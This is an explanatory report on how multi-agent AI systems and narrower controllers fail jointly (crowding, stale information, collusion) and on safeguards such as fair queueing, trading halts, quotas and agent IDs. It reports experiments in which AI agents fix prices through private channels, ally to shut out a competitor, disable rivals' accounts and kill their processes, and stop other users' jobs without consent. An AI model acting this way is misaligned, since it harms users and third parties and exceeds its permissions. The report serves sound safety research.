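Much of this carries over, at least in simulations. Groups of AI agents have crowded onto one server while another stood idle, flooded a shared queue and formed alliances that left a third party with nothing. The mechanisms that carry over best are overreaction to a shared signal, stale information and incompatible habits, none of which depends on learning after deployment. Unlike congestion controllers, AI agents can also read rules, write to one another and agree on a plan. These abilities sometimes prevent a joint failure, but they also make price-fixing and sabotage possible.

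### How AI agents differ from narrower controllers

An agent's feedback loop is usually slow. The simulated trading agents took minutes over each decision. This gives people time to step in, so failures that are over within seconds become less likely. But a slow reaction can still be too strong, and agents often move a whole job or sell a whole holding at once. They can also write programs that run much faster than they do. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth started background programs that checked for a slot 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per accepted job.

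Most agents run on a language model that stays frozen while they work, so they can't retrain against each other as Q-learning sellers do. This makes slow drift into cycles or collusion less likely. But agents respond to earlier events in a task, and they may not need much practice to collude. Anthropic put between three and eight agents with equal costs in a pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, far sooner than Frick's pricing programs learned to collude. Without a channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also match if they competed prices down to cost.

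Many agents run on a small number of base models, which makes correlated responses more likely. When 30 agents running the same model started a software project at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run the same model.

Communication can make joint failure less likely because an AI agent, unlike a congestion controller, can ask who else is using a resource. How much this helps depends on whether the message arrives in time and whether the recipient acts on it.

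A bidding program can hurt others only through its bids, but an agent can act in many more ways, so joint failures among agents are more varied and potentially more harmful. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and told none of them about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing competing processes.

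### Crowding onto one server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested correlated response directly. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each had one job and chose between two servers each round. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a perfect split would have finished all the jobs in two rounds. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, then the eight that still had a job all went back to A, and finishing took four rounds. Without the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

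In a harder version, server A broke down and recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left and received a correct record showing that A had just processed a job. If seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, they would have finished eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A, finishing about six jobs and leaving B idle. Agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B and finished an average of 4.9. Crowding was also against each agent's own interest, because when all nine chose A, each had a two-in-three chance of success, while any one of them could have switched to B and been certain to succeed.

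Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, groups finished 7.3 jobs on average when the nine agents received different numbers, but only 5.1 when all nine received the same one. Both arrangements used the same set of numbers, and agents chose A about equally often overall (73% and 74%), so the difference came entirely from whether agents in the same group varied their choices or all made the same one. Gemini agents also did better with different numbers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna agents hardly responded to them.

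Crowding matters only when capacity is tight. In tests with six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round, server A could have finished every job alone, and crowding did no harm.

Giving agents different labels may not separate them. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, asked two copies of a model to collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the randomness in the model's answers turned off, the pair never finished, even when one agent was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both changed their choice in the same way. Randomness helps, but only up to a point. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same odds, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

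(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If agents choose among eight targets independently and at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is 87.5% for two agents but only 21% for five. Yuan and colleagues did better by instructing each agent to divide the work among the whole team and then take the part that matched its own label. In their own tests, agents given this instruction succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict what the others would do.

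### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents that work for different people also have different goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users drew on one limited resource. They compared one agent serving everyone with a team that had a separate agent for each user. The table gives results for teams whose agents could send messages. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5.

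| What the users shared | What the researchers measured | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| One or two machines for testing four programmers' code | Value of code released on time, relative to the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
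| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |
| A group food order or booking | How often the result honoured one user's special request | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often as with one agent |

When the agents sharing the computing budget couldn't send messages, their scores fell to 7% and 2%. In the clinic, though, silent teams matched or beat talking teams with every model except one. With Opus 5, the silent team succeeded 81% of the time and the talking team 69.5%. The clinic agents could all read shared patient notes, so they had another way to pass on information.

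The agents often failed in different ways from narrower controllers. Congestion controllers can fail by all overreacting at once, whereas many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who looked only at the total value of finished work might miss the problem.

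The food orders and bookings failed for a more familiar reason, as agents acted on old information. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the final order had been sent the user's special request. But it could see that message at the decisive moment in only 47% to 67% of runs. The group honoured the request in 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent could see the message then, and in 19% to 36% of the runs where it couldn't.

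The comparison favours the single agent in one respect. The researchers mostly scored results for the group, and the single agent received every user's request directly, whereas each separate agent had instructions from only one user. A user whose agent takes half the budget for a minor job may be satisfied. Some of the gap therefore reflects a conflict of interest, which even perfect coordination between self-interested agents might not remove. That conflict does not explain the idle agents and unread messages, which helped no user.

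### Queue-jumping and price-fixing

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 kinds of group failure. In one scenario, agents A, B and C competed for a single graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and then $150 an hour, which no agent could afford. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

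Agent A used this power in four of six runs and never to help B, which was next in line anyway. When promotions were free, A and C tended to promote each other until both had finished, which used up the 20 cheap hours and left B unable to complete its job. In the logs, A described C as an ally. An $80 fee for each promotion made this outcome less common.

Under the rules of this test, no agent would have finished if the three had taken turns, because their first stages would have used 18 hours and the remaining two would have been too short for anyone's second stage. The alliance completed two jobs, but it also cost B the $500 that an agent earned for finishing its first stage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents will shut out a competitor than that they will waste a scarce resource.

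Huang and colleagues also tested three sellers who could message each other over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at least 50% above cost. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the sellers were told to value long-term returns, and three of five when they also had a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per setup are too few to show which instructions matter. Still, the results suggest that agents who can communicate don't always collude, although Anthropic's pricing game alone might have led one to expect that they would.

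### From GovSim to newer tests

An older set of experiments tested whether agents can preserve a resource that renews itself. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which includes a shared fishery. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to a limit of 100. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to only 50, too little for the same catch the next month.

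Most of the 2024 models in GovSim fished too much. Even the best group sustained its resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was essential to success. The five agents in each group all ran the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), so GovSim's standard design didn't test separately developed agents.

Later studies changed what the agents could do. In GovSim, agents given Yuan and colleagues' instructions for dividing up work had a total catch of 400, compared with 207 for agents instructed to predict the other agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write and enforce their own laws, including fines and expulsion. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When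 there were too few fish to feed everyone, the advantage disappeared, and the agents voted down laws they had proposed that would have saved the group.

GovSim results can also be hard to interpret, because a survival rate doesn't measure how far a group fell short of the best feasible outcome. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) addresses this by calculating what a planner in charge of the whole resource could have achieved.

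### One base model or several designs

Agents that share a base model risk correlated response, while agents with different models risk mismatched conventions. Ezaki and colleagues' figures can illustrate both risks. Nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents all chose server A and finished six jobs. Gemini agents chose server B 68% of the time. If two Gemini agents replaced two Sol agents and kept choosing B at that rate, the mixed group would finish about 7.4 jobs, because the Gemini agents would often use the server that the Sol agents left unused. If the task instead required all nine agents to meet at one server, the all-Sol group would always succeed, while the mixed group would succeed only about one time in ten.

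This calculation assumes that agents behave the same way regardless of which other agents are present, which may not be true. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All ten agents survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, though the Gemini agents committed crimes throughout. None survived in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns. Three survived in the mixed town, where agents behaved differently from agents with the same model in the single-model towns.

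The mixed town also struggled to agree on rules. Its agents cast more votes than those in any other town, but their approval rate was close to 55%, the threshold below which the researchers would call it gridlock. The Claude agents voted in favour 98% of the time. This fits the idea of mismatched conventions. The survival figure is weaker evidence, because two of the four models had lost all their agents even in single-model towns. If agents in the mixed town had shared the fates of their single-model counterparts, about half would have died anyway.

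Using different brands of model doesn't guarantee different behaviour either. Four models from two companies crowded onto server A, and all three models in the trading simulation tended to sell on the false report.

### Overload on a live service

The clearest real case of many owners' agents straining a shared service is GitHub, where software developers store and share code. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese article on GitHub's outages, reports that the service received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By early 2026, it was receiving 275 million in a single week. The article attributes the increase to AI agents. GitHub had at least eight major incidents in the first three months of 2026.

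The growth continued, and in August *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a new traffic peak had caused capacity failures and an outage. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes GitHub's own account of the outage, which lasted almost eight hours. Traffic overwhelmed the equipment that distributes requests in one region. One component had reached its limit, but GitHub had set its automatic scaling to track the wrong measurement, so it added no capacity and the failure spread.

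Trade reporters often blame AI directly for GitHub's outages, as Okemwa (2026) does in *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*. Agents probably account for much of the extra load, but several outages had other immediate causes. Before the 9 February outage, GitHub's engineers had shortened the refresh time for stored user settings from 12 hours to two. Updates then arrived six times as fast and overloaded a central database. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, named three underlying problems: rapid growth in load, services that depended too closely on each other, and too little protection against badly behaved clients.

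None of these accounts shows agents reacting to one another. A million agents that each save their work on their own schedule can overload a service through their combined load. GitHub's experience is therefore good evidence that agents from many owners can strain shared infrastructure, but not that they oscillate, collude or synchronize outside a simulation.

The best-known group incidents involved agents that coordinated too well. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews cases in which several agents running one developer's models worked together in harmful ways. None of these cases involved separately built agents from different companies.

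### Does testing agents one at a time miss the main risks?

Hammond and colleagues argue that this carries over to AI agents. They divide group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (they cooperate against others' interests). Making each agent faithful to its owner can't prevent conflict if the owners want incompatible things. For example, the three agents that fought over a programming language were all trying to carry out their instructions.

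*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, adds that the available remedies depend on who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, as when an advertising platform runs every bidder. Several organisations may accept common rules, as when vendors' apps run on one mobile network. On the open internet, there may be no central authority. As control becomes less centralised, the organisation that deploys an agent is less able to prevent a failure by itself.

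One of Huang and colleagues' experiments supports the case for group testing. They gave a model ambiguous requests, such as a booking for a place whose name several towns share. Alone, the model always asked what the user meant. When it passed work to other agents in a chain, neither it nor any downstream agent able to spot the ambiguity ever asked. The experiment used only three runs per condition and the now outdated GPT-4o, but someone who had tested the model only on its own would have wrongly expected the chain to ask.

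Other group failures are easier to predict from individual behaviour. Ezaki and colleagues measured how often agents chose each server, then calculated how many jobs a new group would finish if its members chose independently. In the conditions where choices varied, the prediction differed from the actual average by only 0.06 jobs. A developer can therefore learn a lot by testing agents individually and calculating what would happen if thousands of copies acted the same way. This calculation works less well once agents can respond to each other, as they did in the simulated towns and the fight over programming languages.

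### Can agreed rules and negotiation prevent these failures?

The most hopeful evidence comes from the clinic, where three sentences of instructions improved the agents more than they could improve any narrower controller. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above that of the single agent without these instructions.

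Instructions worked less well elsewhere. In the group orders, rules against overriding other users helped, but separate agents still did much worse than a single agent. A technical restriction was more effective. When the ordering system blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them.

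A rule can also backfire if it leaves some agents free to choose. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a low random number to use server B and let the others choose. The rule raised the number of jobs finished from 6.0 to 7.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5 agents but lowered it from 6.3 to 5.3 for GPT-6 Luna agents, because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B.

Negotiation seems to be improving. In Anthropic's experiment where agents fought over which programming language to use, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. But Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so more capable models weren't always gentler. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by holding a contest to choose the language. The losers gave up their tasks, so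 two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier than it would be between agents from rival developers.

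## Which safeguards make separately built controllers safe to combine?

No single safeguard is enough, but the safeguards with the best evidence act inside the shared system. They limit what a controller can do to the others, however its developer built it. Rules for developers and better training can also help, but they require someone to predict which controllers will share the system.

### Fair queueing

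An ordinary link sends packets in the order they arrive, so a sender that fills more of the buffer gets more of the link's bandwidth. With fair queueing, each connection has its own queue and the link serves the queues in turn.

Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, worked out how to share a link fairly when packets differ in size. Taking one packet from each queue in turn would favour senders with large packets. Their switch instead gives each packet a finish number, which marks when the packet would be complete if the link sent one bit from every waiting queue in turn. On a busy connection, this is the finish number of that connection's previous packet plus the new packet's size. The switch sends the packet with the lowest number next.

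Suppose the film comes in packets of 1,500 bytes and the game update in packets of 500. The film's packets get the numbers 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500, and the update's get 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on. The link therefore sends three update packets for every film packet, and both connections send the same amount of data. If the film's sender suddenly adds 100 packets, they get numbers from 6,000 up and wait in the film's own queue, while the update's packets continue as before. When the buffer is full, the switch drops packets from the longest queue.

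Demers and colleagues simulated a sender with no congestion control that transmitted at twice the link's speed. With an ordinary queue, the sender shut out a file transfer and an interactive session almost completely. With fair queueing, both got their fair share, and the flooding sender got much less than its fair share because the switch also counted its lost packets against it.

Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld (2019), in *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness*, tested traffic from six major content providers under conditions similar to a home connection. Some of the providers' controllers divided the bandwidth very unequally. FQ-CoDel, which combines fair queueing with early packet drops that keep queues short, reduced the unfairness.

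Fair queueing also makes testing a controller alone more informative, because other senders can no longer take its share of the bandwidth or fill its queue. They can still change the size of that share. On a link of 100 megabits per second, a connection gets all 100 when alone, 50 with one competitor and 25 with three. Such changes are a weakness of the learned controllers that Mazilu and colleagues tested, which all performed poorly when bandwidth and delay kept changing.

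### What fair queueing leaves unsolved

A sender that overfills its own queue still delays its own packets and can waste capacity. When Demers and colleagues combined fair queueing with crude senders that couldn't slow down enough, useful throughput was 12% below the best possible, partly because the senders kept retransmitting lost packets. Fair queueing therefore still needs good controllers, but it rewards them. In a test that mixed crude senders with adaptive ones, the crude senders got more throughput than the adaptive ones with an ordinary queue, but less with a fair one.

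A sender can exploit this if it knows which kind of queue it faces. *Fair Queuing Aware Congestion Control* (2022) describes a design that checks for fair queueing when a connection starts. If it finds fair queueing, it uses a controller that keeps delay low. Otherwise it uses the more aggressive PCC, because the low-delay controller would lose bandwidth to other senders. The result of the check may become wrong later, since the bottleneck can move to another link.

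Users can also cheat by opening more connections. If one user opens nine and another opens one, the first gets 90% of the link. *Piece of CAKE* (2018) describes a home router system that divides capacity first among devices and then among each device's connections, which would restore the even split. But someone still has to decide what counts as a user. Demers and colleagues considered sources, destinations, individual programs and source–destination pairs, and found a drawback in each. Counting by pair, for instance, lets a malicious source take more by sending to many destinations. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, a set of slides from the Internet Congestion Control Research Group, makes the related objection that equal shares for connections don't match what customers pay for.

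Mishra, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Congestion Control Heterogeneity on the Internet with Approximate Performance Isolation*, consider a separate queue for every connection impractical at internet scale. They tested fewer queues on six connections with different controllers. When all six shared one queue, the delay-sensitive controllers starved. They then put the three buffer-filling controllers in one queue, the two delay-sensitive ones in another and BBR in a third, which came close to the result with six queues. Their prototype, Santa, sorts connections automatically by how much of the buffer each one fills, and it runs on a real programmable switch.

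Many internet users may already have some protection. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that competition between controllers rarely decides how much bandwidth a connection gets. Internet providers often limit and isolate each customer's traffic, most connections are short, and a video stream needs only a limited amount of bandwidth. The film and the game update go to different households, so they might never compete, but two large downloads in one household still could.

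Brown and colleagues looked for signs of competition in about 9,900 speed-test connections. They set aside more than half for having too little data, and nearly all the rest because an application, a receiver or a mobile link probably limited the speed. Only 35 remained. They acknowledge that such data can't settle the question. If competition is in fact rare, the unfair splits in laboratory tests matter less in practice than they appear to.

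### Trading limits and halts

Unlike fair queueing, which works all the time, an emergency limit acts only when something has gone wrong. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), US exchanges responded to the 2010 flash crash with trading pauses for individual stocks. They later replaced these with Limit Up-Limit Down, which also restricts the prices at which stocks can trade.

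Under the LULD Plan, large stocks have the 5% band and five-minute pause that Wang and Saxena simulated. If one of these stocks has averaged $25 over the previous five minutes, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. Many smaller stocks have a 10% band.

The simulation showed that a price band based on a moving average can miss a gradual fall. During a steady fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so a large stock would have to fall by about 2% a minute to reach the limit.

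Pausing trading in one product can disturb others that depend on its price. On 24 August 2015, US markets paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold other securities. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the prices of such funds fell freely while nearly half of the securities they held had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* summarises testimony from Eric Noll, who ran a brokerage, that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, which prolonged the problem.

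A separate rule can halt trading across the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the first threshold four times in March 2020, once just a second after the market opened.

### Do halts calm selling or speed it up?

US exchanges, with advisers from trading firms, concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the March 2020 halts calmed the market without causing harm. Price volatility quickly subsided after trading resumed. But the index closed 12% down on one of those days, and volatility might have subsided without a halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the exchanges' own industry group, reports a similar improvement.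 It also reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

Others have found a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being unable to sell later rush to sell as the market approaches the threshold for a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed in a model that market-wide halts can have this effect, and its analysis of market data agreed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster near the threshold in March 2020. This is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market that reaches a 7% fall is already under heavy selling pressure.

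*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite for automatic interruptions. Trading slowed and became less aggressive as prices approached the threshold, regardless of whether the threshold was public or how much high-frequency trading there was. The findings may differ because a short interruption gives investors less reason to panic than a halt that could last all day.

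China's experience in January 2016 fits that explanation. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day, so investors who returned after the pause knew a further drop of 2 percentage points could lock them in. The market closed early on two days within a week, and regulators suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, because a tight threshold could backfire.

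### Tests before release

In March 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, updated its guidance on new congestion controllers. Duke and Fairhurst, in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, set out the questions that the IETF must consider before it endorses a design. Some concern a controller that shares a link only with copies of itself:

- Does it back off almost completely under extreme congestion?
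- Does it avoid long queues and heavy packet loss? BBRv1 failed here, because several BBRv1 connections could cause lasting losses when the buffer was small.
- How do copies share capacity, and how do short and long connections affect each other?

The designers must also test whether the controller could starve the IETF's standard controllers, measuring the delay and loss it causes as well as bandwidth shares. The tests should cover a representative range of speeds, delays and buffer sizes, and the designers must examine what happens when the route changes. The range matters because fairness can depend on the setting. Sage, for example, shared fairly with CUBIC in one published setting but not in many others.

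Operators should not make experimental controllers the default. They should use one only where they are measuring the results and can switch it off if it causes problems. This rule is sensible for learned controllers too, because short tests predict their behaviour poorly.

The guidance has two large gaps. It sets no pass/fail thresholds, so the IETF community has to judge how much unfairness is acceptable. Developers also don't need the IETF's approval to release a controller. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge this and point to CUBIC and BBR, both widely used before any standard described them. CUBIC became a proposed standard only in 2023, 15 years after its designers published it.

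Financial firms face legal duties instead. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the EU's detailed rules for algorithmic trading firms, a firm must test an algorithm before using it and check that it won't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must first deploy the algorithm with preset limits, such as on the number and value of orders. Each year it must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It must also be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once. Trading venues must provide realistic test environments.

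US rules put more weight on controls at the point where orders enter the market. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to have limits on orders and controls for orders that appear to be mistakes, and a broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. Knight Capital's failure led to the SEC's first penalty under this rule. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed testing duties for automated traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020 in favour of broader principles for exchanges.

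These duties could catch a faulty server like Knight's more easily than a joint failure. Firms often test a trading program on recorded prices, but a recording doesn't react to the program's orders. Even a live test environment won't contain competitors' secret algorithms. A mobile operator, by contrast, can profile the apps it plans to combine, as PACIFISTA does. It is also hard to measure how many crashes the trading rules have prevented, because crashes are rare and firms keep their test results private.

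### Auctions and charges that change incentives

The owner of a system can make harmful behaviour less profitable instead of restricting controllers. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed doing this with batch auctions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so being first is worth a lot. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $100.01 and public news makes them worth $100.10. Ten fast firms try to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel. If all 11 are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time only once in 11. To cover its losses from selling at the old price, it must set a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

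In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and processes them together at one price. The market maker has time to cancel its quotes, and the fast firms have to outbid each other on price. Budish and colleagues argue that batch auctions would make markets more liquid. They found that chances to profit from price gaps between two linked S&P 500 products typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per chance hardly changed, so competition on speed had not removed the gain.

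Stock exchanges already use batch auctions to open and close trading each day, and Taiwan's exchange used them for ordinary trading until 2020. But holding an auction every tenth of a second wouldn't have helped much against Wang and Saxena's trading agents, which spread their sales over several minutes. If everyone wants to sell, a batch auction still produces a low price.

Simulated markets can test such rules on programs that learn. In *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality*, Lussange and Gutkin (2023) simulated 500 traders that used reinforcement learning. Prices became more volatile when the market allowed smaller price steps, and market quality improved when trading was more frequent. Because the model is based on daily prices, the second result is only weak evidence against batching, which delays trades by a fraction of a second.

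Changing auction rules can also have side effects. Charging winning advertisers their own bids stopped the simulated cycles among autobidders, but in other simulations it let Q-learning bidders settle on low bids.

A congestion charge makes senders pay for the congestion they cause. In the late 1990s, Frank Kelly and colleagues analysed networks that raise the price of capacity until demand fits. Suppose the film's sender will spend 8 cents a second and the update's sender 2 cents, on a link of 100 megabits per second. At a price of 0.1 cents per megabit, they buy 80 and 20 megabits per second, which fills the link. Neither gains by opening more connections, because each pays for its total traffic. However, the sender with more money gets more capacity, and prices can oscillate if senders react too strongly or too late.

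Briscoe proposed a similar scheme for data centres that uses an allowance instead of a running price. Each customer pays for the right to cause a certain amount of congestion. A customer that sends 80 megabits per second while the network drops 1% of packets uses its allowance at 0.8 megabits per second. When the network is uncongested, the customer uses none. Such schemes remain mostly proposals on the public internet, where senders would need contracts with networks they never deal with directly.

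Adding a penalty to a controller's reward is easier but protects less, because the penalty applies only during training. It also failed to make Aurora fairer when Mbrice and Liu tried it.

### Training with varied partners

Developers can also prepare a controller to work with unfamiliar controllers by training it with partners that follow many different policies. Astraea trained only with copies of itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested the more varied training in a two-player cooking game. They trained a set of partners in separate runs and also kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. An agent then trained with all of them did better with human players than agents trained only with copies of themselves.

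Suppose partners in the lever game are equally likely to have settled on any of the nine levers worth 1. Training with all nine kinds of partner doesn't help in a single round, because any choice among the nine levers still matches only one partner in nine. If the game has many rounds, the agent can learn to copy its partner's last choice, which works from the second round onwards with any partner that sticks to one lever.

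But two agents that have both learned to copy will swap levers forever. If one starts with lever 3 and the other with lever 7, the first moves to 7 as the second moves to 3. Copying only half the time, at random, would solve this, since they would then have a 50% chance of choosing the same lever each round. An agent would probably learn to do this only if its training included other agents that copy.

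Developers can't train a controller with products that don't exist yet, but they can hold some partners back from training and test the controller with them, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) did with the *Melting Pot* set of games. A good score shows that the controller can handle some unfamiliar partners, though a rival's next product might behave differently from all of them. Training with varied partners also doesn't ensure fairness. If the reward counts only the controller's own throughput, practice against many partners may teach it how to exploit them.

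### Applying these safeguards to AI agents

Rate limits and quotas are the closest equivalent of fair queueing. Online services commonly limit how many requests an account can make. A service could go further and keep a separate queue for each owner, so that an agent checking 30 times a second would only lengthen its own queue. Separate queues would target the flood of requests that agents sent in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, though nobody tested them there.

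But agents' tasks can't always be divided as neatly as network traffic can be divided into packets. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with a shared graphics processor, taking turns would have left every agent with an unfinished job, so a service would need to reserve enough time for whole jobs. Fixed quotas also waste whatever capacity an idle agent leaves unused, whereas fair queueing passes it on to others.

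A limit per owner works only if the service can identify each agent's owner. Otherwise, one person could run nine agents and collect nine shares. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that would show other parties which system they are dealing with and help investigators after an incident. Trading accounts already help investigators in this way, which is why researchers could reconstruct the 2010 crash. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. An identifier also reduces privacy, and it doesn't prove that the agent will behave well.

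Stop mechanisms outside the model have been tested most directly. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, combining hard limits with a freeze in the agents' trading software removed nearly all the extra damage. The market-wide guardrail that Breeden raised is still only a research question.

Testing in mixed populations is in one way easier for AI agents than for trading programs, because a developer can often rent a competitor's model. But the developer still won't know the private instructions, tools and memory that other owners add. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty products form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions or the number of copies.

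| Safeguard | Who could impose it | Evidence from narrower controllers | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues or quotas | Whoever runs the shared service | Fair queueing reduced unfairness in tests with real providers' traffic | Request limits are common, but their effect on joint failures is largely untested |
| Identification | Services, with help from standards bodies | Account records helped investigators explain crashes | Mostly proposed |
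| Market-wide halt | Exchanges and regulators | In live use, with disputed effects on selling | Simulated, with mixed results |
| Stop mechanism outside the model | Brokers and the firms that deploy agents | A legal duty for EU trading firms | Worked well in one detailed simulation |
| Tests with other products | Platforms, regulators and standards bodies | In use for networks and trading, with no clear measure of failures prevented | Small research experiments |
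| Batch auctions or congestion charges | Whoever runs the market or network | Exchanges use batch auctions, while congestion charges for internet traffic are mostly proposed | Proposed |
| Training with varied partners | Developers | Helped in cooperative games | No test yet with agents from many rival developers |

### Who can act when nobody owns the whole system?

Reid and colleagues point out that controls for AI agents on the open internet depend more on shared rules and public infrastructure. Still, organizations that control access to something the agents need can add safeguards without a global agreement. A network operator can install fair queueing on its own link without asking any sender's developer. Similarly, a code-hosting service can limit requests, a broker can block orders, and a payment firm can cap an agent's spending.

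Admission tests are harder to impose this way. A platform can refuse an untested agent, but the agent's owner can often use another platform, and a public standard has little effect if services accept agents that ignore it. Governments could require testing by law, as the EU did for trading algorithms, but they would first have to decide which agents need it and what counts as passing.

Local controls also miss problems that spread between services. If one market freezes its agents, they may sell related assets in another. US exchanges handle this with agreed thresholds, regular joint tests and a shared conference call when a halt looks likely. Even so, in each of the four March 2020 halts, staff at the main futures exchange had to halt trading manually about a minute after the stock market crossed its threshold. Traders exchanged a total of about 4,400 contracts during those gaps.
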